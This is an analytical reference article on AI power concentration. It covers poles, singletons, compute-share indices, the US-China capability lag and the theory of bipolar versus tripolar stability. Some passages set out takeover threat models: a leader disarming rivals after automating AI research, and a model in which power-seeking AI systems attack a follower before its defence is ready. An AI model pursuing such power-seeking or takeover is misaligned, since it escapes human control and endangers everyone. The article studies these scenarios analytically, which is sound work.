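# Worlds with Two or a Few Dominant AI Powers

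## What counts as an AI power, and what lies between one and many

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could leave most power with a single actor, with very many, or with a few. Power held by a few could take the form of a contest between the United States and China, a small club of companies that build the most capable systems, or a world where a handful of actors hold the newest systems and everybody else uses older ones. Much of the vocabulary comes from international relations, where scholars classify periods by their number of great powers, or poles. By the usual count, the Cold War had two and the 1990s had one. Applying this count to AI takes some care because several of the candidates are companies and a lead in AI may last only months.

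A *pole* is an actor with enough AI-based power that no other actor can ignore it or easily overrule it. A start-up with an excellent model isn't a pole if its government could easily close it down. A rich country that only rents AI services from abroad isn't one either, because the most powerful actors can ignore it when they make plans.

### Where the power comes from

AI power starts with compute, the computing power that developers use to research, train and run models. Compute consists largely of chips in data centres, so money can buy it and governments can, up to a point, control who gets it. Skilled researchers turn compute into models, and a model gives its owner power once people use it. In the economy, it does work that people would otherwise do. Armed forces can use it for cyberattacks or to coordinate swarms of drones. Developers can also use models for AI research, which may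 matter most because a lead in AI could then produce a larger lead.

Who ends up powerful depends partly on which ingredient of AI is scarce. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) argued that if hardware is the bottleneck, influence will roughly follow existing wealth and political power, because computing power is fairly widely distributed and easy to buy. Breakthroughs in algorithms are less evenly distributed, since one company or a small group might plausibly find a critical one but would struggle to get control of most of the world's chips.

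That is one reason to allow for companies as well as states among the poles. In *The AI Balance of Power*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, Adam Segal describes the AI world as bipolar, dominated by the United States and China. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the computing performance of the world's AI chip clusters, and China had about 15 percent. But Segal also treats the leading developers as geopolitical actors. American private investment in AI exceeded $109 billion in 2024, while the federal government spent roughly $3.3 billion on non-defence AI research in fiscal year 2025. The companies also understand their systems better than regulators do, and in a dispute over taxes or content rules, they could cut off a weaker state's access to their models and compute.

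China and the United States differ in how their companies relate to the state. According to Segal, the Chinese Communist Party is in command even when its interests diverge from those of the technology firms. No single Chinese company stands out either. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts dozens of Chinese firms with competitive models. DeepSeek grew out of a side project at a hedge fund, and the food-delivery company Meituan trained a strong model entirely on Chinese chips. If one or two of these firms fail, China stays near the frontier. So China is a plausible state pole with no obvious company pole inside it, while the United States is a state pole containing several companies that could also be poles.

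### One pole: the singleton and the decisive lead

One end of the range is a *singleton*, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. This agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it can control the major features of its domain, such as taxation and the allocation of territory. The term is broader than "world government" and doesn't imply tyranny. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine (one that far surpasses human abilities), or even a moral code that everybody finds it worthwhile to obey and enforce.

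All of these can solve global coordination problems, including arms races, but a single failure would affect the whole world. When one state adopts a ruinous system, its neighbours may overtake it, its people may leave, and reformers can point to better examples abroad, but none of these remedies is available under a bad singleton.

A *decisive strategic advantage*, a term from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, is a lead in technology and other resources large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". An actor could have this advantage and decline to use it, so having it does not necessarily lead to a singleton.

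Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, reconstruct how AI is supposed to produce such a lead. In their account, once AI systems do most AI research, progress depends mainly on how good one's existing systems are. The leader therefore keeps pulling further ahead, and even a small initial gap becomes impossible to close. The leader then uses its systems to develop cyberattacks that disable an enemy's means of retaliation, effective missile defences, and huge numbers of autonomous drones. Finally, it disarms its rivals, or threatens to, while suffering little harm itself. Amadori and colleagues call this the dominance doctrine. Many experts reject it. Some agree that AI will advance this quickly but expect humans to lose control of the resulting systems, in which case no state wins. Others expect AI to automate a great deal of work without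 upsetting the military balance.

The main reason to doubt that anyone could attain such an advantage is that rivals might catch up too soon. The technology writer Dan Wang, quoted by Sam Roggeveen in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, expects Chinese developers to follow closely if American ones reach superintelligence. Unless the advantage were decisive at once, the United States would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, commenting on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on the relevant chapter of Bostrom's book, thought that very fast change that took most of the world by surprise could give one project a decisive lead. Short of that, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

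A country can also be much stronger than its opponents without being able to dictate to them. Mateusz, in *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*, notes that the United States was far more powerful than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and failed in all three. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, drew the opposite lesson from the 1991 Gulf War in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*. The coalition lost 31 tanks and destroyed more than 3,000 with technology that was better but not unfathomably so, and he suggests that a lead of one to three years on superintelligence might be just as decisive. The examples differ in what the stronger side wanted. Superior weapons were enough to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, which was the coalition's goal in 1991, but not to remake Iraq after 2003, and world domination is closer to the second task. Mateusz allows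 that a less than decisive lead might still improve a country's bargaining position or even win it a war, though with sizable losses.

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the timing question into a small model. Their poles are neither states nor companies but AI systems that seek power on their own account. The leader starts first, and the follower starts after a lag, *LT*. Both need the same time, *TT*, to become capable of acting at all. From there the leader needs an attack time, *AT*, and the follower a defence time, *DT*. The attack is ready at *TT* + *AT* and the defence at *LT* + *TT* + *DT*. *TT* appears on both sides and drops out, so the leader ends up alone if

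*AT* < *LT* + *DT*.

If the follower is seven months behind and needs three months to build a defence, an attack succeeds if the leader can mount it in under ten months. In one illustration, where the lag is probably months while attack and defence take days, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein put the probability of a single winner at 92 percent or more. That figure rests on strong assumptions: the leader attacks as soon as it can, bargaining never averts the conflict, and an attack always works against a follower without a finished defence. These assumptions fit the United States and China badly. Both have nuclear weapons and have prepared against each other for decades, so part of the defence time has arguably already passed. Aschenbrenner holds that superintelligence would defeat even a nuclear deterrent, an important claim that nobody can test in advance.

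### Two poles, a few, and tiers

If no one gets a decisive advantage, or someone gets one but doesn't use it, several AI powers can coexist. A *duopoly*, or bipolar world, has exactly two, here usually the United States and China. An *oligopoly* has a small number, roughly three to six, which can be states or companies. The upper limit is a convention, but there is a reason to keep it low, because the number of pairs that have to reach an understanding grows quickly, from 15 with six actors to 190 with twenty.

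In a *tiered world*, one or a few actors have the most capable AI, while many others trail them by months or years. The term describes the gap between the top actors and the rest, whereas "duopoly" and "oligopoly" describe how many actors are at the top, so a world can be both tiered and a duopoly.

The boundary between a duopoly and a singleton is not obvious. In the 2017 article, Bostrom described a singleton as a regime in which the major problems of global coordination and bargaining are solved, and added that many human wills might shape the future under it. On that reading, if Washington and Beijing settled every important question jointly and could enforce the result, they would be a singleton with two members rather than a duopoly. An agreement that covered only AI, and that either side could leave, would not make them a singleton.

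Suppose that five American companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, reach the frontier and nobody abroad does. Whether this is an oligopoly depends on whether the US government can easily overrule them. If officials can direct what the companies build and whom they sell it to, the United States is the only pole, however hard the five compete. Otherwise, each company is a separate pole, and the government has to bargain with them.

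The evidence on this is mixed. Companies have no armies, and Christiano commented under KatjaGrace's post that others would be more likely to confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than to see the firm start taking theirs. The American government has already used some of its power against a firm. After a dispute with Anthropic over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation in September 2026. Yet, as Segal observes, American forces were relying on Anthropic's Claude model in operations in Iran when the Pentagon acted. The government could not readily do without the company it was punishing. Segal concludes that there is no stable balance between the firms and the state, which seems right. Any claim about the number of poles therefore has to specify whether it counts states, as it should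 for a treaty, or mostly companies, as it should for a decision to release a model.

Two states can form a duopoly even when one of them is behind. China counts as a pole as long as the United States can't ignore or easily overrule it. The research group Epoch AI finds that every frontier model since 2023 has come from the United States and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. That gap would cost China its status as a pole only if the United States could turn its lead into a decisive advantage before China responded. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* raises the possibility that American firms are already widening the lead by using AI to speed up their next models.

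An average score can also mislead, because a country may be close behind in one skill and far behind in another. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers found that a leading Chinese model performed significantly below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks. That result may be more useful than a general score for judging military power.

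AI power can look more diffuse than it is, especially when developers keep their best models private while older ones spread. A world full of good *open-weight models*, which anyone can download, run and modify, is still tiered if a few laboratories privately use much stronger ones. Comparisons of published models miss this private lead. Suppose an open-weight model matches a commercial model three months after the commercial model's release, but the developer had already used the commercial model internally for four months before releasing it. The public lag is three months, but the real lag is seven. If developers began to hold models back for longer, the public lag could shrink while the real lag grew.

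### The scene in December 2026

Gul describes the American frontier at the end of 2026 as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a comparison by the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the publicly available models on 3 December. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, performed at a level that an Anthropic model had reached about three months earlier. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, puts the usual delay at two to five months and the cost of using open models at about a tenth that of closed ones in some settings, according to 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告* (2026), a Chinese news report. The leading American laboratories also have stronger models that they haven't released. On the definitions above, this is a tiered arrangement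 that combines a duopoly of states with an oligopoly of American companies.

### Four tests, and the question of durability

How good or bad such a world would be depends on how it handles four problems, including racing and arms control. Fear of falling behind may push the powers to build AI systems faster than they can make them safe. The powers may also be unable to agree on limits, or to verify that everyone is keeping to them.

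Misuse is the danger that actors other than the poles use AI to cause harm. An arrangement handles this danger well if it keeps dangerous capabilities away from criminals, terrorists and reckless users, even when one pole is more careless than the others. Lock-in is the danger that a set of values or rulers becomes fixed for a very long time and later people cannot change it.

An arrangement might pass all four tests but not last long enough for that to matter. One pole may gain so large a lead that the others can no longer resist it, or the technology may become so cheap and widespread that no actor's share stands out.

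## Measuring how concentrated frontier AI is

Economists summarise a list of unequal shares with the *Herfindahl-Hirschman Index* (HHI). To compute it, take each actor's share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

HHI = *s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²

A single actor with a 100 percent share scores 100² = 10,000, while many tiny actors together score close to zero. Squaring the shares gives large actors extra weight. If one actor has 70 percent and three others have 10 percent each, the largest contributes 4,900 of the 5,200 total.

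An HHI is easier to interpret when converted into the number of equal-sized actors that would produce the same score, which is 10,000 divided by the HHI. This works because *n* actors with equal shares have an HHI of *n* × (100/*n*)² = 10,000/*n*. The lopsided group of four above is equivalent to 1.9 equal actors. American competition authorities treat a market as highly concentrated when its HHI is above 1,800, which is equivalent to fewer than about 5.6 equal firms. They set that threshold to decide which mergers deserve scrutiny, so it's only a rough guide for AI.

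### Five developers, one country

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates the compute that five leading developers used at the end of 2025. The unit is the H100-equivalent, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip according to its published specifications.

| Developer | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Share of the five (%) | Share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
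| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 28.4 | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 25.8 | 668 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 19.4 | 377 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 16.3 | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 10.0 | 101 |

The squares add up to an HHI of about 2,220, which corresponds to 4.5 equal developers.

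The wide ranges change this less than one might expect. Choosing values within the ranges to make the five developers as equal as possible gives 2,060, or 4.9 equal developers. Choosing values to make them as unequal as possible gives about 2,810, or 3.6. Either extreme would occur only if several estimates were wrong at once, each in a particular direction.

The ranking is much less certain, since DeepMind could easily have been ahead of OpenAI. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the uncertainty comes from gaps in what the companies disclose. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical power of the data centres it uses, but the figure for Anthropic rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI, its rival, wrote for investors. Google and Meta don't reveal how they divide their chips between their frontier labs and their other businesses.

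Leaving out every other user matters far more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives a best guess of 16 million H100-equivalents for all working AI compute at the end of 2025, of which the five used about 38 percent. If the remaining users are all small, the HHI for the whole world falls to about 325, the score of 31 equal actors. But much of the remaining compute is used for work that has little to do with the frontier, such as selecting advertisements and social-media posts, generating images, or running older open-weight models. So 2,220 is the better figure for the contest to build the most capable systems, and 325 is the better figure for AI computing in general.

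The same five developers have an HHI of 10,000 when grouped by country, because all of them are American. This result depends on the choice of companies, since the dataset leaves out Chinese developers. Segal's figures for chip clusters, 75 percent American and 15 percent Chinese, give an HHI of at least 5,850, equivalent to about 1.7 countries with equal shares.

### Why other counts disagree

Other ways of counting give very different results. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, computes the HHI at each stage of the AI supply chain and finds that models are among the least concentrated stages, far below chipmaking tools or refined minerals. The table compares three of those figures with the ones above and with an estimate for chip ownership.

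| What is counted | Counted by | HHI | Equal actors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used by five developers, end of 2025 | company | 2,220 | 4.5 |
| The same five, as shares of all working AI compute | company | at least 325 | at most 31 |
| AI chips owned, end of 2025 | company | at least 1,160 | at most 8.6 |
| Model use on the OpenRouter platform, July 2026 | company | 1,149 | 8.7 |
| Frontier models released, 2025 | developer | about 490 | 20 |
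| Frontier models released, January to July 2026 | country | 5,539 | 1.8 |
| Compute used by the same five developers | country | 10,000 | 1 |

The developer figure is so low partly because it counts every release equally. The 2025 sample contains 164 "frontier" models, and a modest one adds as much to its developer's share as the most powerful model of the year.

The usage figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many companies. Akimitsu warns that it doesn't cover all AI use, and it leaves out people who use ChatGPT or Claude directly. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66 percent of OpenRouter's activity in July 2026. But cheap models can be used a lot and still bring in very little revenue. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10 percent as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

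Owning chips is also different from using them. Epoch AI finds that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world's total and Meta about a tenth. If the other three companies split the rest of the 71 percent evenly, the HHI for ownership is about 1,160. An uneven split would make it higher.

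OpenAI and Anthropic own almost none of the hardware they run on, so a contract can change who uses compute without changing who owns it. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent an entire data centre, with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor SpaceX. Applying that lease to the December 2025 estimates would raise the HHI for the five developers from 2,220 to 2,360. Use is probably the better guide to who can build the strongest model next year, but ownership shows who could cut off a laboratory in a dispute. Measured by ownership, OpenAI and Anthropic look much less like independent poles.

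The figures by country also need care because the HHI can't distinguish a duopoly from a dominant power with many weak followers. Two equal powers score 5,000, and a single power with 71 percent of the total and many tiny rivals scores about the same. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models and American ones 68, which gives an HHI of at least 4,040. The partial figure for 2026 is higher, at 5,539, though it rests on only 23 models. This rise need not mean that one country is winning, so the HHI always has to be read alongside the shares.

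### How far behind the followers are

An HHI also doesn't measure how far ahead one developer is in time. Five developers could have equal numbers of chips while one of them was a year ahead. The usual measure of this gap is *lag*, the time between the frontier reaching a level of capability and a follower reaching it.

To measure lag, researchers first need a common scale of capability. Averaging benchmarks (standardised tests for AI models) doesn't work well, because 60 percent on an easy test means less than 60 percent on a hard one and few models have taken every test. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing body, borrows a method from school examinations. CAISI treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every task together. A model of ability *θ* solves a task of difficulty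 *δ* with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^−(*θ* − *δ*)).

A model has an even chance of completing a task when its ability equals the task's difficulty. On CAISI's ability scale, each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. In spring 2026, the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93 percent of the time on tasks that DeepSeek V4 Pro has an even chance of completing.

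The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) applies the same idea to whole benchmarks, and also accounts for scores rising more steeply with ability on some benchmarks than on others. On its scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) is at 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5 (August 2025) is at 150.

Epoch AI measures the gap between the United States and China by taking the best Chinese score on each day and counting back to the last day when the best American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The gap has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4.

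The measured lag depends on which release it is counted from. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. The American frontier had stood at about 150, GPT-5's score, until Google's Gemini 3 Pro raised it to 153.5 on 18 November 2025. Epoch's rule counts from Gemini 3 Pro in this case, so Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. The lag is more than eight months if counted from the release of GPT-5, which Kimi K2.6 roughly matched.

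CAISI uses the second method when it compares DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5 and finds a gap of eight months. This explains only part of the difference between the two organisations' estimates, because CAISI also fitted trend lines through each country's leading models and again found a gap of about eight months.

### Why eight points can be four months

Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026 the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), with a 90 percent range of 7 to 11 points. In October 2025 it had estimated a gap of three months, or about 7 points. The newer figures of four months and 8 points seem inconsistent, because the top ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace an 8-point gain takes nearly seven months.

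Most of the discrepancy comes from a generous test of whether an open model has caught up. Because every score has a margin of error, Epoch AI recalculates the index many times from resampled benchmark results. An open model counts as level with an older closed one if it scores higher in at least 5 percent of these runs. If the open model must have the higher score outright, the lag grows to six months.

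The rest probably comes from the frontier moving in jumps. Three days after Kimi K2.6 appeared, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro raised the top score to 159.4, 7.8 points above the Chinese model's. At the average pace, a gain of that size takes between six and seven months. But only five months had passed since an American model, Gemini 3 Pro, first beat Kimi K2.6's score, because it had raised the top score past that level in one jump.

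Six months seems the better estimate of how long followers normally take to catch up. Anyone preparing for dangerous capabilities in open models should plan around four months, the shortest time in which a follower has plausibly done so.

Newspapers often report the gap as a percentage, which is worse. ChinaTechNews.com (2026), in *China narrows the AI gap with the US*, reports research by Bloomberg Intelligence that put the gap at 6 percent, the lowest so far, compared with 9 percent a month earlier and 10 to 15 percent over the preceding year. By October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026) put it at around 3 percent. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025*, which drew on users' votes between pairs of chatbot answers, reported that the gap had already fallen to 1.7 percent by February 2025.

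Percentage gaps between scores depend on where the scale begins. Kimi K2.6's score was about 5 percent below GPT-5.5 Pro's, but if Epoch had set its scale 100 points lower, the same two models would be 13 percent apart. A record-low percentage gap can also coincide with a long lag in time. In November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* of a gap of up to nine months, which is well within the range of gaps since 2023.

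### Public tests, private tests and unreleased models

DeepSeek V4 looked much stronger in its developer's report than in tests by CAISI, a government body. It was roughly level with American models about two months old on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, but with one eight months old on CAISI's benchmarks, which include non-public tasks.

Public tests can understate the gap between models, partly because scores near the maximum leave little room for a difference. DeepSeek V4 scored 90 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 96 percent on a public set of graduate-level science questions. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites software in another programming language, they scored 44 and 78 percent. Another likely reason is that developers tune their models to well-known tests. Epoch AI suspects that makers of open-weight models do this more aggressively, so it thinks its estimate of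 how far those models lag may be too low.

A technical fault is another possible explanation. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty setup there could lower the scores. That is unlikely in this case, because CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 itself and reproduced one of the developer's published results as a check.

The same thing happened with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, whose coding ability the company placed between that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. But CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench. Overall, GLM-5.2 was similar to GPT-5.2, which was released six months earlier.

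The lag in cybersecurity has varied. GLM-5.2 did comparatively well there, matching a model only four months older in CAISI's tests. Similarly, the UK AI Security Institute's (UK AISI's) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open models are four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 narrow tasks and the seven-month figure from simulated attacks on whole networks, which UK AISI considers weaker evidence because it has few of them. By October, however, the lag was six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a newer Z.ai model, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

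Average lag can also hide the fact that a model has crossed a threshold. When UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. It never gained full control of the target program in 41 exploit-writing tasks, while the best models did so in about 20. But it completed the entire network attack in one of ten attempts, and one success may be enough for an attacker who can try ten times. Kimi K3 also beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, its strongest competitor there, on 12 of the 35 benchmarks published by Moonshot, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*

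All of these evaluations predate the current American leaders. In November 2026 Epoch's newsletter put Claude Fable 5.2 at 174 on the ECI, five points above the previous record, and about a week later Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Five points are about four months of progress at the average pace. A release like this immediately widens the gap in points, but not a lag in months measured from when the leaders passed the followers' current level. The jump will increase that lag only if followers take unusually long to match it.

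Comparisons limited to publicly available models can understate a developer's lead. CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 gives an idea of by how much, because it included Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had made available only to selected organisations. On a test of writing working exploits for a web browser, GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent and GPT-5.5, the best of the generally available models tested, scored 41 percent. Mythos Preview scored 57 percent, so including it nearly doubled the gap. Measuring compute can partly reveal such hidden leads, since a large data centre is harder to keep secret than a model. But it is a rough measure, because developers also use compute to serve customers. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and a developer could shift that balance without outsiders noticing.

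### Forecasts, and what to watch

OpenAI and Anthropic together used between 15 and 20 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Epoch AI asks what would happen if the two kept quadrupling their compute every year while the world total tripled. Their joint share would then grow by a third annually. Starting from 20 percent, after *t* years it is

share = 20% × (4/3)^*t*,

which doubles in about two and a half years and reaches 80 percent in just under five. If the two divided that 80 percent equally, the HHI for world compute would be at least 3,200, about the score of three equal actors.

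Epoch AI calls this a naive illustration. OpenAI's compute grew fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, and the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025, but a year or two of data is little to extrapolate from. Also, once the leading laboratories use most of the world's compute, their compute can grow only as fast as the total. Continued fourfold growth would then require spending on chips and data centres, which was already approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, to more than double every year. Epoch AI thinks that would be feasible only if AI were dramatically speeding up economic growth; otherwise, the leaders' growth would slow.

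The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects the concentration sooner, with two laboratories controlling most of the world's usable compute by the end of 2028, according to the newsletter The AI Corner. He assumes that their capacity triples each year while the world's doubles, so their share grows by half annually, compared with a third at Epoch's rate. Starting from Epoch's range, their share at the end of 2028 would be 51 to 68 percent at Patel's rate and 36 to 47 percent at Epoch's. Whether two companies have a majority of the world's AI compute by then thus depends on a modest difference in growth rates that nobody can predict with much confidence.

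If AI were moving toward a single dominant company, the gap between the first and second developers would be widening, both in compute and on the ECI. There is little sign of this yet. The top two models are roughly tied, and in November Epoch AI found that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold for OpenAI. While Anthropic is the smaller of the two, its faster growth makes their spending more equal. If the same rates continue after Anthropic overtakes OpenAI, their spending will become less equal.

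China's lag on private tests and its supply of chips are the numbers to follow for signs that the United States is becoming the only state pole. China's chip supply already looks poor. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. China's lag has not grown so far. If it begins to grow on private tests, which developers can't prepare for, the chip shortage is probably starting to hold China back.

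If frontier AI were diffusing, the lag on those same private tests would shrink, and the share of compute outside the leading laboratories would hold steady or rise. The lag could also shrink because the leaders were holding models back for longer, and outsiders could rule that out only if they knew when a developer finished training a model as well as when it released it.

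## Whether two, three or more powers make a stable system

Since the 1960s, political scientists have argued about whether two great powers keep the peace better than several. They were thinking mainly of the Cold War and the European wars before it. But most of their arguments depend on how many powers there are and how easily strength can grow or change hands, so we can ask which of them still hold when the strength comes from AI.

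Part of the dispute is about the word "stable". Deutsch and Singer, in *Multipolar Power Systems and International Stability* (1964), define it broadly to mean that no state becomes dominant, most states survive, and large-scale war does not occur. A system can meet one of these conditions and fail another. For example, Europe's main powers all survived the eighteenth century even though they fought each other repeatedly. Poland, a weaker state, did not survive.

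### Two powers or many

Kenneth Waltz, an American theorist of international relations, argued in "The Stability of a Bipolar World" (1964) and *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that a system with two great powers is more stable than one with several. Each of the two knows where its main danger lies, watches the other constantly and answers any gain it makes. Each also relies mostly on its own strength. When France left NATO's military command in 1966, the United States lost little, because its security had never depended on French troops. In 1914, by contrast, Germany's only dependable ally among the great powers was Austria-Hungary. Germany couldn't risk its collapse, and a quarrel in the Balkans pulled in most of Europe. In the 1930s, several powers that could have stopped Germany together each hoped that another would do it.

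Waltz (2000) argues that as the number of powers grows, uncertainty about their relative strengths multiplies, and it becomes hard to estimate how strong and united a coalition would be. But when there are only two powers, they watch each other so closely that they tend to see remote events as threats, as the United States did in Vietnam. In *The Origins of War in Neorealist Theory* (1988), Waltz considers such overreaction the lesser evil because it leads to extra spending and limited wars, whereas miscalculation among several powers can lead to a general war.

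Deutsch and Singer start from the number of pairs among *n* powers, which is *n*(*n* − 1)/2. Two powers form one pair, three form three and five form ten. Every pair is an opportunity for trade or alliance. With many powers these ties cut across each other, so opponents in one dispute may be partners in the next. Haas (1970) describes this "interaction opportunity" hypothesis as one of the most elaborate arguments in the debate. The other part of the argument is that a government can give each of the other powers, on average, 1/(*n* − 1) of its attention, which is all of it with two powers, half with three and a quarter with five. If an arms race or a war requires concentrating on one opponent, both should be rarer when there are many powers.

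More pairs also means more pairs that can quarrel, and a simple calculation shows what the attention argument has to assume. Suppose the risk of war within a pair is proportional to the attention one side pays the other. Total risk is then proportional to

*n*(*n* − 1)/2 × 1/(*n* − 1) = *n*/2,

which makes five powers two and a half times as dangerous as two. Now suppose that a war requires both sides to be absorbed in the quarrel, so that the risk is proportional to the product of their attention. The total becomes

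*n*(*n* − 1)/2 × 1/(*n* − 1)² = *n*/(2(*n* − 1)),

which falls from 1 with two powers to about 0.63 with five. On these assumptions, larger numbers are safer if it takes two obsessed parties to start a war and more dangerous if one is enough. An AI power that could disable a rival by surprise would need only its own obsession.

Deutsch and Singer did not expect a world of many powers to last forever. If great powers occasionally perish and no new ones arise, the number must eventually fall to two or one.

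The historical evidence doesn't settle how many powers make a stable system. Evidence on the related question of whether equal or unequal power is safer is also mixed: according to *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (Powell, 1996), some studies find an even distribution more stable, and others find the opposite. The Cold War is the best example of a two-power peace, but both powers had nuclear weapons for most of it, so it's hard to know how much of the peace was due to there being only two powers.

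### The trouble with three

Three powers may be a special case. In *Deadly Imbalances* (1998), the political scientist Randall Schweller argues that the world before the Second World War had three poles: the United States, the Soviet Union and Germany. With three, each power fears that the other two will combine and leave it without an ally of equal strength. Schweller also considers the powers' aims, since two that want to overturn the existing order can cooperate against a third that is content with it. In August 1939, Stalin signed a pact with Hitler rather than joining Germany's opponents, and the two partitioned Poland. Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later.

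Motin argues in *Two's Company, Three's a Crowd* that three-power systems have been more warlike than systems with two or many powers, based on the kingdoms that succeeded Alexander the Great's empire and two periods of Chinese history. The two weaker powers usually ally against the strongest, but when one power suddenly declines, the other two race to exploit its weakness. Something like this happened in sixth-century China, where both northern powers seized territory from the southern Liang dynasty after a rebellion had wrecked it.

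These cases date from times when conquest was profitable and nobody had nuclear weapons. Motin nevertheless applies the lesson to the present and counts the United States, China and Russia as today's three poles. Russia has no comparable position in AI, so the world could have three military poles but only two AI poles.

### When powers can hand over strength

Game theorists have reached almost the reverse ranking. In *The Theory of Games and the Balance of Power* (1986), Wagner finds that systems of two, three, four or five powers can all be stable, and that three is, in a well-defined sense, the most stable number. Emerson Niou and Peter Ordeshook developed a closely related theory in the same year.

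In the basic version of these models, each power has resources, which it fights with and wants more of. The total never changes. Each power knows what the others have, the stronger side always wins and takes the loser's resources, and nobody can enforce a promise. A power with more than half of the total can therefore defeat all the others together, so the others will do whatever they can to stop it from getting that much.

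Suppose three powers hold 120, 100 and 80 units, so that half the total is 150. If the first two threaten the third, the second cannot let the first take more than 30 of the third's units, because the first would then have more than half and could turn on the second. War can therefore bring the first power at most 30 units, and the third can offer it those 30 without a fight.

| | First power | Second power | Third power |
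|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 120 | 100 | 80 |
| If the first two divide up the third | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| If the third hands 30 units to the first | 150 | 100 | 50 |

After the transfer, the first power has 150 units, exactly half the total. It can't defeat the other two, who also have 150 between them, and they will jointly resist if it tries to take one more unit, because they would both lose their independence if it succeeded. The second also has reason to leave the third alone, since a war between them would give the first an opportunity to take more. All three survive, although the third has lost three-eighths of its resources. It could have made a transfer to the second power instead, but would have had to give up 50 units.

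The second power gets 100 units from this bargain, compared with 150 from the war. Wagner, whose own game doesn't permit gifts, points out that the bargain therefore works only if the transfer is complete before the second power can respond. Otherwise the second power can make a counter-offer, and the second and third powers combine against the first when the first tries to collect.

In Wagner's own game, the victim survives because the attackers can't trust each other, and neither can stop its ally from taking advantage of the division of the spoils. Wagner suggests the American–Soviet conflict over the division of Germany as a possible example. This distrust probably also explains his surprising finding that binding agreements may make a system less stable, since two attackers who could commit to a safe division would have no reason to spare anybody.

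Stability here means that all the powers survive, even if they lose some of what they have. If three powers have 100 units each, any two can threaten the third, which would have to hand over 50 units to save itself. Wagner accordingly finds that the more stable of the peaceful distributions are unequal. This partly reconciles his account with Schweller's, since a system of three can preserve all its members and still be full of threats and shifting alliances.

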